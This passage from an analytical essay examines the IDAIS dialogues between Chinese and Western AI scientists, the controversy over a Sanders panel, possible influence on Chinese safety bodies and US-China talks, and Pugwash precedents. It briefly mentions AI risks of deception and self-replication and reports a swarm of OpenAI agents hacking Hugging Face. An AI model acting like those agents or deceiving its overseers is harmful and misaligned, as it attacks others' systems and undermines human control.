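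Sanders used the panel to support the government talks. In his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he recalled the scientists' warning and urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines". He did not mention the IDAIS signatories in the statement, although they had made a similar demand in Beijing two years earlier.

### How Xue's institute reported the evening

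Chinese readers of English could find two accounts on the website of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue is dean. The first, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026), appeared on 6 May. It does not mention Bessent, Fox News or the *Post*, and a reader would conclude that an American senator had welcomed Xue and that everyone had agreed.

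The institute wrote that the scholars had "issued a joint warning", but they signed nothing that evening and only answered a senator's questions, sometimes giving different answers. It also wrote that the participants wanted AI governance to be treated as a global public good, a phrase that neither Xue nor Zeng uses in Pekingnology's extracts. In the transcript, Xue suggests working together on safety standards, technology and protocols. His institute's account makes his proposals more ambitious by adding that the two countries should recognize each other's standards and monitor risks together.

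A week later the institute published *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), which includes only Xue's exchanges with Sanders. The institute labelled it a transcript, but its wording differs from Pekingnology's. Xue calls AI a change that "we must learn how to cope with" in Pekingnology's version, but one that people must "learn how to embrace" in the institute's. The institute may have published his prepared text, since the differences are mostly polish and both versions include his admission that China's system has weaknesses. The institute's version omits the exchange about children, with its remark on true and accurate information.

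This is a mild form of reuse. The institute used the Capitol and a famous senator to show that people abroad listen to its dean, and it left out the hostile reception. Xue and the institute gained most. The party-state may also have gained a little, because the first article describes China's approach to regulation without criticism while reporting on an event attended by American scholars and a senator. But the article attributes that description to Xue and does not claim that Tegmark, Krueger or Sanders approved of Chinese policy.

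Pekingnology is also sympathetic to the two guests, but it told readers about the criticism of the event from Fox News, the *Post* and Bessent before giving the transcript.

### Whose reputation suffered

The panel could have done harm in two ways, which critics of such meetings tend to conflate. It might have given Beijing legitimacy, and it might have cost Western advocates of AI safety credibility, because opponents could now present them as China's helpers. Advocates could lose influence even if Beijing gained nothing, as long as enough people believed the accusation. In their 2023 handbook, Fynn Heide and his co-authors had warned about advocates losing credibility but not about Beijing gaining legitimacy.

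The evidence that Beijing gained legitimacy is thin, consisting mainly of two items on a university institute's website and Grogan's assertion. The accusations that Heide and his co-authors had predicted, however, are easy to find. Stoll described Xue and Zeng as Sanders's "Chinese allies", and Butler called Sanders China's "useful AI idiot". *The US-China AI war heats up*, in the Washington Examiner, went further, claiming that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders.

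The accusation against Sanders also spread to people who worry about AI in general. At the panel, Tegmark had been pleased with the breadth of the opposition to uncontrolled AI, which he jokingly called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quoted the joke. Lydia Moynihan of the *New York Post* described much the same breadth as sinister. In a column quoted in *AI and the New McCarthyism*, from the newsletter Nonzero, she wrote that "AI doomerism" had brought together socialists, Hollywood unions, organizers of the January 6 protest and Chinese government officials.

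The hostile articles put nearly all the blame on Sanders and said little or nothing about Tegmark and Krueger. Fox News mentioned Tegmark only as a speaker. The Free Beacon compared Chinese propaganda outlets to American groups that pay for journalism about AI, such as the Future of Life Institute, but did not mention that Tegmark, the institute's founder, was on the panel.

Some of the wider claims about Chinese influence were also weak. Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, published an investigation accusing actors linked to China of amplifying opposition to data centres. Domino Theory criticized it for lacking rigorous independent research and cited Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting arguments that Americans already had. Ryan Fedasiuk of the conservative American Enterprise Institute doubted the accusation would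 work politically, since it amounts to telling hundreds of millions of Americans that the Communist Party paid for their opinions.

At least one safety group seemed anxious not to appear soft on China. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to win over conservatives, told Axios that the American government must talk to China "from a position of strength" and that the Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary. He was talking about the coming summit, not the panel, and he may simply believe it. But if he had to say this before he could discuss safety, the suspicion of softness was already making his work a little harder.

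The episode therefore shows an attempt to reduce Tegmark's influence, but not that he lost any. Nobody has reported evidence of a loss, such as a lawmaker who had listened to him before April and refused to see him afterwards. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, even listed the panel among the signs that AI safety was entering the political mainstream.

Events in September also suggest that the damage was limited. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders invited Tegmark, Hinton and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to address senators of both parties. The invitation came from the same senator, so it is weak evidence of what anyone else thought of Tegmark. In April, Responsible Statecraft had described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk, but two days after the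 date set for the briefing, a group of Democrats called for AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). The group included no Republicans, though, and most of the politicians who had attacked the panel were Republicans.

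## Meetings with officials and effects on policy

Senior Chinese officials heard about two of the IDAIS statements directly from the scientists, though Sanders's critics seem not to have noticed the statements. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day on the discussions that led to the red lines and met officials and company heads on the second. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names only one of these people, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives, and argued that countries had to coordinate to manage the risk of deceptive AI.

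On the second day of the Venice meeting, policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, joined the scientists to discuss how the international community could carry out the proposals. IDAIS doesn't name the policymakers or their countries.

The organizers reported that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but they reported no reaction from those in Shanghai. The enthusiasm is weak evidence of support, because officials are unlikely to criticize a proposal when three Turing Award winners present it in person. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI, Hinton stressed that AI must remain under human control, and Long kept to the official position that both development and safety matter.

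### Who endorsed whom

The *Financial Times* drew a stronger conclusion, describing the presence of Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting as a signal of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, reproduces the passage.

The newspaper was probably right about the forum, because foreigners can hardly hold a closed meeting in Beijing with a quasi-government host, and then see senior officials, unless somebody in authority approves. It is less clear that the officials endorsed the outcome, which included a proposal for foreign audits. One Slashdot reader objected that their presence only meant "we're watching", and attendance alone doesn't show whether the newspaper or the reader was right.

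The second day in Beijing was close to a track 1.5 meeting. If the organizers' account is complete, officials were not involved in the drafting, because they came after the scientists had worked out the red lines. However, the *Financial Times* reported that the scientists issued the statement in the days after the meeting, so an official's comment could have affected the final wording. There is no sign that this happened, and the final statement kept the audit proposal.

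In the endorsement that the newspaper described, the state was lending its approval to the scientists, whereas critics fear the reverse. The Chinese participants probably gained most, because a professor can more safely warn that AI might wipe out humanity once senior officials have listened politely. The organizers gained evidence of their access to officials, which they advertised. The party-state may have gained some recognition abroad for listening to scientists, but it gave up most of the possible publicity, since the officials stayed anonymous and national media apparently ignored the meeting.

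Access to officials was also uneven. The organizers mention no comparable session with senior American officials in their accounts of the first four dialogues, although some such officials may have been among the policymakers in Venice.

### What the statements may have achieved

If the statements made AI safer, that could justify a small gain in legitimacy for Beijing. The table grades the evidence for each effect that might be credited to the statements. *Documented* means a source shows the connection. *Plausible* means the people, timing or wording fit a connection, but other explanations fit too. *Unsupported* means there is little evidence beyond an assertion or a coincidence of dates.

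| Possible effect | Grade |
|---|---|
| Signatories helped to build CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute | Documented |
| The dialogues themselves helped to bring CnAISDA about | Plausible |
| IDAIS ideas influenced CnAISDA's first proposals | Plausible |
| IDAIS ideas influenced the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines | Plausible |
| IDAIS ideas influenced Chinese companies' safety commitments | Unsupported |
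| Chinese leaders learned from IDAIS to talk about human control | Unsupported |
| The statements informed the government talks of 2024 | Unsupported |
| The dialogues made Beijing readier for the government talks of 2026 | Plausible |
| The London statement led to the government talks of 2026 | Unsupported |

### The road to CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues provide the best evidence on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They trace it to a small group of well-connected experts, including Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who wanted a Chinese AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

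The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced publicly in June 2024 at the annual conference of BAAI, which had hosted the Beijing dialogue three months earlier. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it in response to comments by Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA debuted in Paris the following February, at an event hosted by Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

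IDAIS signatories were involved at nearly every stage, but that doesn't mean IDAIS was the cause. The organizers presumably invited people such as Fu and Xue because they already had influence, and Fu had led work on principles for safe and controllable AI as early as 2019. Singer and colleagues include the Oxford statement among the events that drew Chinese experts into the international discussion. But their examples of what made AI safety a respectable policy priority in China are the Bletchley summit and a one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023.

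The dialogues may still have helped by giving these experts practice in working with foreigners and something to show officials at home. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, judged that BAAI's most significant contribution to AI safety was probably promoting international cooperation, citing BAAI's close involvement in IDAIS as an example.

CnAISDA is a more modest achievement than the term "safety institute" suggests. When Singer and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025, it seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, while the British institute had been set up with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its member institutions did. Its website was only in English. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

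CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the Communist Party probably supported it mostly to take part in international discussions, and less out of fear of a catastrophe. If IDAIS helped create CnAISDA, it helped give foreign governments someone to talk to about dangerous models, but it also helped Beijing gain recognition.

### Looking for the scientists' words

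The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, is the closest match to the IDAIS statements. It calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause catastrophic or existential harm. The Beijing statement was about red lines, and the Venice statement proposed early-warning thresholds five months before the Paris event. The document also mentions "various consensuses formed within the scientific community", which may well refer to IDAIS.

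The Chinese version calls for early warning of dangerous systems but leaves out the thresholds. It also calls for scientists to "further" establish consensus on red lines, which implies that they have already started.

The resemblance is probably too close to be a coincidence. But two signatories' institutes hosted the event, so the document is mainly evidence that the signatories repeated their ideas in a body with government support. Huo Fupeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that support in July 2025, according to Concordia AI, but he did not adopt the document's proposals for the government.

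The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further and tried to measure how close existing models were to its own red lines. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing AI risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and AI research without adequate human control. Most of these risks had appeared in the Beijing statement. The laboratory also published a technical report on tests of 18 models against the framework.

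People from both organizations had signed IDAIS statements, so the ideas could easily have reached the framework through them. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who is not a listed signatory, had already proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024. The framework also resembles those of AI developers elsewhere, as Concordia AI notes, and the laboratory could have borrowed the approach from them. Its tests would improve safety whatever their origin, especially if other Chinese developers started to use them.

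The statements have a weaker link to company commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models and support frontier safety research. Singer and colleagues present these promises as a domestic version of commitments that companies made at the government summit in Seoul that May. Concordia AI's summary of the Chinese promises includes no red lines.

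One signatory, Hu Naying of CAICT, was well placed to influence the later version of the commitments. CAICT promoted them, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* shows that she also chaired a governance group at the industry alliance that had released them. She signed the Shanghai statement the day before CAICT and its partners released the update in July 2025, though work on the update had surely begun earlier. The update added wording about the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and a promise to take part in international dialogues on safety, but it didn't define the frontier risks that companies should prevent.

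The evidence from individual companies is slightly more encouraging. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement. Lee's company, 01.AI, signed them in early 2025, almost a year after he met the scientists. But another Chinese company, MiniMax, signed at the same time as 01.AI without any known connection to IDAIS.

Chinese leaders talked about human control of AI before most of the dialogues. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that warns about superintelligence, quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations from July 2023, three months before the first dialogue. The ambassador compared uncontrolled AI to a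 "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to press the stop button.

Official language later became more detailed. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, and the official account called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi Jinping repeated much the same list in a speech in July 2026. These measures resemble the Venice proposals, but Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, had signed none of the three IDAIS statements published by then. Chinese governments have also long had emergency plans for floods and epidemics, so officials could easily have thought of one for AI on their own.

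Some ideas may have passed from the Chinese scientists to the foreign ones. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper that called AI safety a global public good in July 2024, two months before the phrase appeared in the title of the Venice statement. The scientists in Oxford had used it earlier, so Xue may have taken it from them and then helped to bring it back. The shared phrase doesn't prove that the foreign scientists were teaching the Chinese ones.

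### From Geneva to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they went badly. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The main result came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

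ITU claims that track II statements such as those from Oxford and Beijing "informed" later official negotiations, but doesn't say which negotiations. Its footnote cites a paper whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, so this isn't independent confirmation. The two statements are unlikely to have informed the nuclear agreement, because neither dealt with who controls nuclear weapons. A more likely source is the talks on AI and national security that Fu's centre at Tsinghua had held with American think tanks for years.

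The case for IDAIS's influence looks better in 2026, at least on a calendar.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17–19 April | Scientists in London warn that non-state actors could soon carry out attacks that once required a state |
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing, and China announces an agreement to start an intergovernmental AI dialogue |
| 20 September | Bessent says the United States has proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security |
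| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Bessent describing the talks as an attempt to stop powerful models from spreading "to non-state actors". The London signatories had used the same term a month earlier.

The scientists and Bessent were probably both reacting to the same new AI systems, rather than one influencing the other. Singer points out that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had uncovered security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had already warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Threats to banks are a normal concern for a treasury secretary, so he had reason to worry without the scientists' advice.

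Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, warned on 12 May that non-state actors were gaining the ability to attack with AI. She may have heard about the London meeting, but the term "non-state actors" was also common among people who work on terrorism or weapons proliferation.

There is also no record that Bessent or his staff read the London statement. Tsinghua AIR published it on 27 May, after the summit, though the scientists could have sent it to officials earlier. Bessent's attack on the Sanders panel suggests he would have been unsympathetic to the statement.

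Concordia AI's account of the May agreement doesn't mention IDAIS, and neither do Singer's article or the September report by Lim and Kok. Concordia AI's omission matters most, because its chief executive had signed the Shanghai statement and would have had good reason to mention any influence IDAIS had. But people who pass ideas to governments in private often don't disclose it, so this evidence is not conclusive.

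The incident channel has even more possible origins. The Venice proposal for emergency preparedness was similar but more ambitious. A separate workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on early warning and crisis coordination. In May 2026, four months before the American proposal, Xiao recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents. That July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave both governments an obvious reason to want a way to ask each other what was happening.

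There were other unofficial talks. Singer convenes some between American and Chinese AI experts. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in a track II dialogue on AI and national security. These dialogues overlap with IDAIS. Xue's institute, Fu's centre and the Oxford group that co-hosted the London meeting were all among the organizers of the 2025 workshop. Because the same people discuss the same problem in several dialogues, nobody can say with much confidence which one an idea came from.

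Slower influence is more plausible. Singer thinks the 2026 talks had a better chance than those in Geneva partly because China had begun to invest more in AI safety, so the Americans were no longer alone in taking extreme risks seriously. The Chinese signatories had been arguing for that change since 2023, at home and abroad. Meetings with foreign colleagues may have made them more persuasive, which would be valuable even if no official read a consensus statement in full.

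The governments also agreed to much less than the scientists wanted. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical. They promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and the incident channel, but don't mention red lines, registration of models or inspections. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added in November that the two sides would share testing methods. This is closer to the safety evaluations that the scientists had recommended.

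The channel will reduce risk only if officials answer it. Lim and Kok write that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, expected little change in the competition itself, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

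Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi therefore sounded more like the IDAIS signatories than Trump did. That may be a sign that the scientists' concerns have reached China's top leaders, but China gives up little by calling for coordination while the United States refuses global rules.

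## What the Cold War meetings of scientists show

Hopes for IDAIS rest partly on a precedent cited in the Beijing statement, the coordination between scientists and governments during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. Gardels credits the Pugwash Conferences with influencing the treaties on nuclear tests, missile defence and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash is also a good test of the worry about legitimacy, because historians can now read much of what Soviet officials and scientists wrote about it in private.

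### From a manifesto to a fishing village

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war signed by Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists. He had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who replied cautiously, with the approval of the Communist Party's leaders. Skobeltsyn wanted a meeting to edit the text, but none took place and no Soviet scientist signed, as the historian Fabian Lüscher recounts in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020). IDAIS has already done better than the manifesto in getting signatures from both sides, since Western and Chinese scientists have signed its statements.

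Russell also wanted a conference, and in October 1956 he discussed it in Wales with Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Topchiev's notes, Russell wanted unanimous resolutions and would therefore keep "disputed political questions" off the agenda. The narrow IDAIS texts rest on much the same bargain. The Hungarian uprising had begun two days before they met, and Russell asked Topchiev what he thought of it. Topchiev replied that it was hard to say, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

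Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended the first conference, held in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who favoured friendship with the Soviet Union, paid for it and hosted it on his estate.

### How Moscow chose and briefed its scientists

The party leadership approved a Soviet delegation of four. Three were scientists from the Academy, led by Topchiev, a former deputy minister who had belonged to the party since 1932. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

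The Soviet delegates to the second conference, in 1958, received twelve pages of instructions covering almost every turn the discussion might take. They were to press for an end to nuclear tests and to blame radiation hazards on weapons alone, since Moscow did not want to discredit nuclear power. For the third conference, held in Austria that September, their instructions included condemning American and British actions in the Middle East and promoting Soviet science.

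Chinese scientists attended the meetings too, until China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. The historian Gordon Barrett found that the Chinese Communist Party cared more about their political suitability than their scientific knowledge, told them what line to take and debriefed them afterwards. He thinks Beijing used the conferences partly to hide its nuclear ambitions. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), John Krige objects that Barrett has no evidence that the other participants were fooled. Krige also doubts that the Western delegates were independent. For example, Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, needed no instructions to present the views current in Washington.

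Nobody has published similar instructions for the Chinese participants in IDAIS. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Soviet instructions became public only long after the meetings.

### Campaigns in public, reports in private

The Soviet government started using Pugwash within weeks of the first conference. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told the party leadership that more and more scientists abroad wanted a test ban, and suggested taking advantage of this. On 2 August 1957 the party's Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference in Moscow. By 13 August, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement that cited Pugwash as a positive step and supported their government's latest proposal, a pause in nuclear testing without inspections. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov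 said he was happy that the government took "the same point of view as we do".

Nobody has found reuse on this scale with the IDAIS statements, which China's national media largely ignored. Differences between the texts may partly explain this. The first Pugwash statement overlapped with demands Moscow was already making, and a secretive state could accept a pause without inspections at little risk. The IDAIS statements call for outside checks.

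Publicity of this kind can also backfire. In September 1958 the participants in Austria presented their Vienna Declaration, on the dangers of the nuclear age, to an audience of 10,000. Ten days later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev abandoned the pause in testing he had announced in March.

Topchiev privately recommended Moscow as the venue for the 1960 conference because it would be "politically advantageous for us". The public statement afterwards described the atmosphere as "cordial and constructive", but the Soviet delegates told their superiors that they had argued with the Americans from the beginning. Lüscher explains that Soviet participants had to convince the party that the meetings were useful propaganda and that they had followed orders. They probably exaggerated both in their reports, since scientists who hoped to see foreign colleagues again had good reason to describe the last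 trip as a success.

Topchiev also passed Western ideas to the Soviet leadership. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that small groups of Americans and Soviets hold unofficial talks on disarmament, and Topchiev helped put the idea to Khrushchev in June 1958. The first such talks followed the Moscow conference. But when Szilard wrote a paper defending nuclear deterrence, Topchiev advised the party not to publish it. He explained that the editors would have had to criticize it sharply, which might have offended a valuable contact.

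### The Senate's accusation and the scientists' reply

American critics suspected all this long before the archives opened. The Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page staff analysis, *Pugwash conferences* (1961). Thomas Dodd, the senator responsible for it, called the meetings "communist conclaves". According to Paul Rubinson, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse, the analysis portrayed the American participants as dupes who could not compete with their communist counterparts. Rubinson considers its evidence weak, since it came from favourable articles in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. The analysis also emphasised Eaton, who had accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. A second staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), again examined Soviet attempts to influence the meetings.

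The subcommittee was right about Moscow's intentions, but the Soviet reports give little support to its view that the Americans were dupes. In their report on the Moscow conference, the Soviets complained that the biochemist Paul Doty, among others, repeatedly provoked disputes.

The same subcommittee attacked a text that was more like an IDAIS statement, a petition against nuclear tests that the chemist Linus Pauling had presented to the United Nations in January 1958. More than 9,000 scientists had signed it, including about 2,900 Americans and 3,800 from socialist countries. The subcommittee's investigators alleged that communists had exploited the petition for the "Kremlin's fraudulent peace offensive", as a New Zealand newspaper reported in *PRO-SOVIET BIAS* (*The Press*, 1961).

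The organizers of Pugwash replied that participants came as individuals and as scientists. Eugene Rabinowitch, the main American organizer, argued that scientific training teaches a detachment that politicians often lack. The committee that ran the conferences also distanced itself from Eaton. It found other donors, and for the Moscow conference it declined even his secretarial help, according to a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter.

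When the Soviet participant Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev at a meeting in Austria, some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviets were only repeating their government's position. Topchiev replied that it showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. Phrases shared by IDAIS statements and Chinese policy can likewise be interpreted either way.

The accusation did little damage at first, and Wiesner joined the White House in the year the staff analysis appeared. But conservative senators revived it in 1963, and Rubinson believes such charges encouraged President Johnson to cut the government's links with the group. In the 1990s, *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, a column from the conservative American organization Eagle Forum, still called the conferences' output propaganda. As with the Sanders panel, the harm to the Western participants' reputations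 is easier to document than any improvement in Moscow's.

### The test ban and missile defence

In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences had discussed a test ban, often in technical detail, including how to detect cheating. After the Moscow conference, Wiesner told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. He wrote in 1987 that his Soviet contacts had been "very important" to his efforts. He may have exaggerated his own role when recalling it about 25 years later, but the meetings plausibly gave him, as a presidential adviser, information he could not easily have found elsewhere.

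The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that international networks of scientists and physicians helped change Soviet arms policy from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. Many observers think the networks had negligible influence and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. *Physics Today*'s review of the book found his argument powerful but noted that such views invite accusations of revisionism.

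His best-known case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. American scientists had two reasons for limiting these defences. If one country could stop most incoming missiles, its rival would build more missiles. Defences would also make a first strike tempting in a crisis, because they would then have to stop only the few missiles the enemy had left.

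In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study posted on an effective altruism website, Rani examines each step in Evangelista's argument. Rani finds strong evidence that the Americans persuaded some of their Soviet colleagues. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. There is much less evidence of what happened next. The Soviet scientists had access to their country's leaders, but hardly any record survives of what they told those leaders about missile defence.

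The leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and they may have concluded that the defences would never work. Rani thinks it is about as likely that the leaders would have accepted limits without the scientists' arguments as that those arguments were crucial.

A Soviet memo from September 1972 credits Pugwash with much more. In it, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then led the Soviet group, attributed six agreements to Pugwash's proposals. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists them, including the test ban, the missile treaty and the convention on biological weapons. But Millionshchikov was asking his government to keep supporting the group, so he had an obvious motive to be generous. Gardels's list of achievements is similar and needs the same caution.

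The history of the missile treaty is better evidence for holding meetings than for signing public statements. The Americans changed minds in conversation, much of it outside the main conferences, whereas the Soviet press campaign of 1957 used public declarations. The Soviet government got its propaganda within weeks of the first conference, but the best evidence of a changed mind comes from seven years later. The first IDAIS meeting was only three years ago, so it is too early to expect an equivalent of the missile treaty.

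### Sakharov and the price of association

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became his country's most famous dissident. In 1973 Soviet academicians signed a public denunciation of Sakharov, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize. The physician Evgenii Chazov signed a similar letter dated 26 September 1973, according to the conservative American magazine *Chronicles*. Chazov later helped lead International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and he and his Western partners shared in the group's 1985 Nobel Peace Prize. When reporters asked him about the letter, he said he hadn't expected the questions to start there.

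Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982, but the second letter never reached the meeting he wrote it for. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper for a 2026 conference of historians of science, quotes his complaint that Soviet delegates behaved like "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He wanted the scientists to hold both superpowers to the same standards and to defend persecuted colleagues.

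By then the Soviet authorities had exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. In response, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended exchanges with its Soviet counterpart in 1980. FAS preferred to complain in person, but the Soviets refused its director, Jeremy Stone, a visa. FAS then told the Soviet embassy that it would stop receiving embassy staff unless the ambassador explicitly asked it to. It still disliked the wider retreat from contact, which it described as a swing from neglecting the issue to "excessive compliance in cutting back on exchanges". In 1983, after exchanging letters with Soviet scientists about missile defence, FAS proposed sending a delegation to Moscow.

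Western scientists therefore had options other than silence or a complete break. They could keep talking about weapons while refusing the courtesies that made the other side look respectable. In the terms used for IDAIS, this would reduce recognition without ending the dialogue.

Protest could also hurt the wrong people. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak Pugwash group begged the organizers not to discuss the invasion at a meeting the following year. The organizers refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly, as Krige relates in Evangelista and colleagues. The Soviet Union went on to host more Pugwash conferences. An IDAIS statement that condemned Chinese repression might likewise hurt the Chinese scientists more than the party.

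IDAIS has no public rule for such a case. If Beijing imprisoned a Chinese AI researcher for speaking out, the foreign signatories would have to decide whether to attend the next meeting, and their Chinese colleagues would be under pressure to join in condemning the researcher. They would be wise to discuss this beforehand.

### Missiles are not cucumbers

Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, so a few leaders could limit them by treaty. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and they compete both at home and abroad. Persuading Beijing and Washington would be a large step, but both governments would then have to control firms with a great deal of money at stake. This is a reason to include company executives in the meetings, although they have more to lose from a strict agreement than a physicist at Pugwash did.

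Chinese scientists may also not have the access to leaders that Soviet scientists had. Evangelista argues that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. The physicist Evgenii Velikhov, for example, became a close adviser to Gorbachev, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* in *Physics Today*. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have such access, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. Some IDAIS signatories advise the government, but advising a ministry gives a scientist much less access than Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

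When the Pugwash meetings began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear strategy. Evangelista points out that Chinese and American researchers today have many more contacts. A single dialogue is therefore less likely to be decisive, but it also gives Beijing less recognition, because photographs with foreign scientists are no longer rare.

The economic difference may be the least encouraging. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and fell further behind from the 1970s, which made an arms race hard to afford. China's economy is strong and has been catching up. Khrushchev said that "missiles are not cucumbers", meaning that nobody can eat them and a country needs only so many. Limiting missiles saved both superpowers money, whereas a government that limits AI systems may have to give up some of the income they generate.

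## Scientists' signatures compared with governments' signatures

The Chinese government can appear on a joint text about AI without scientists. Between November 2023 and February 2025, it joined four texts that governments adopted. There are good arguments both that a scientist's signature should be worth less to Beijing than a government's and that it should be worth more. Beijing's actions on these four texts are evidence about which arguments hold.

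### Four texts without legal force

| Text | Who joined | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union | To cooperate more on the risks of the most advanced AI, support research on them and meet again |
| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote; China was a co-sponsor | To promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
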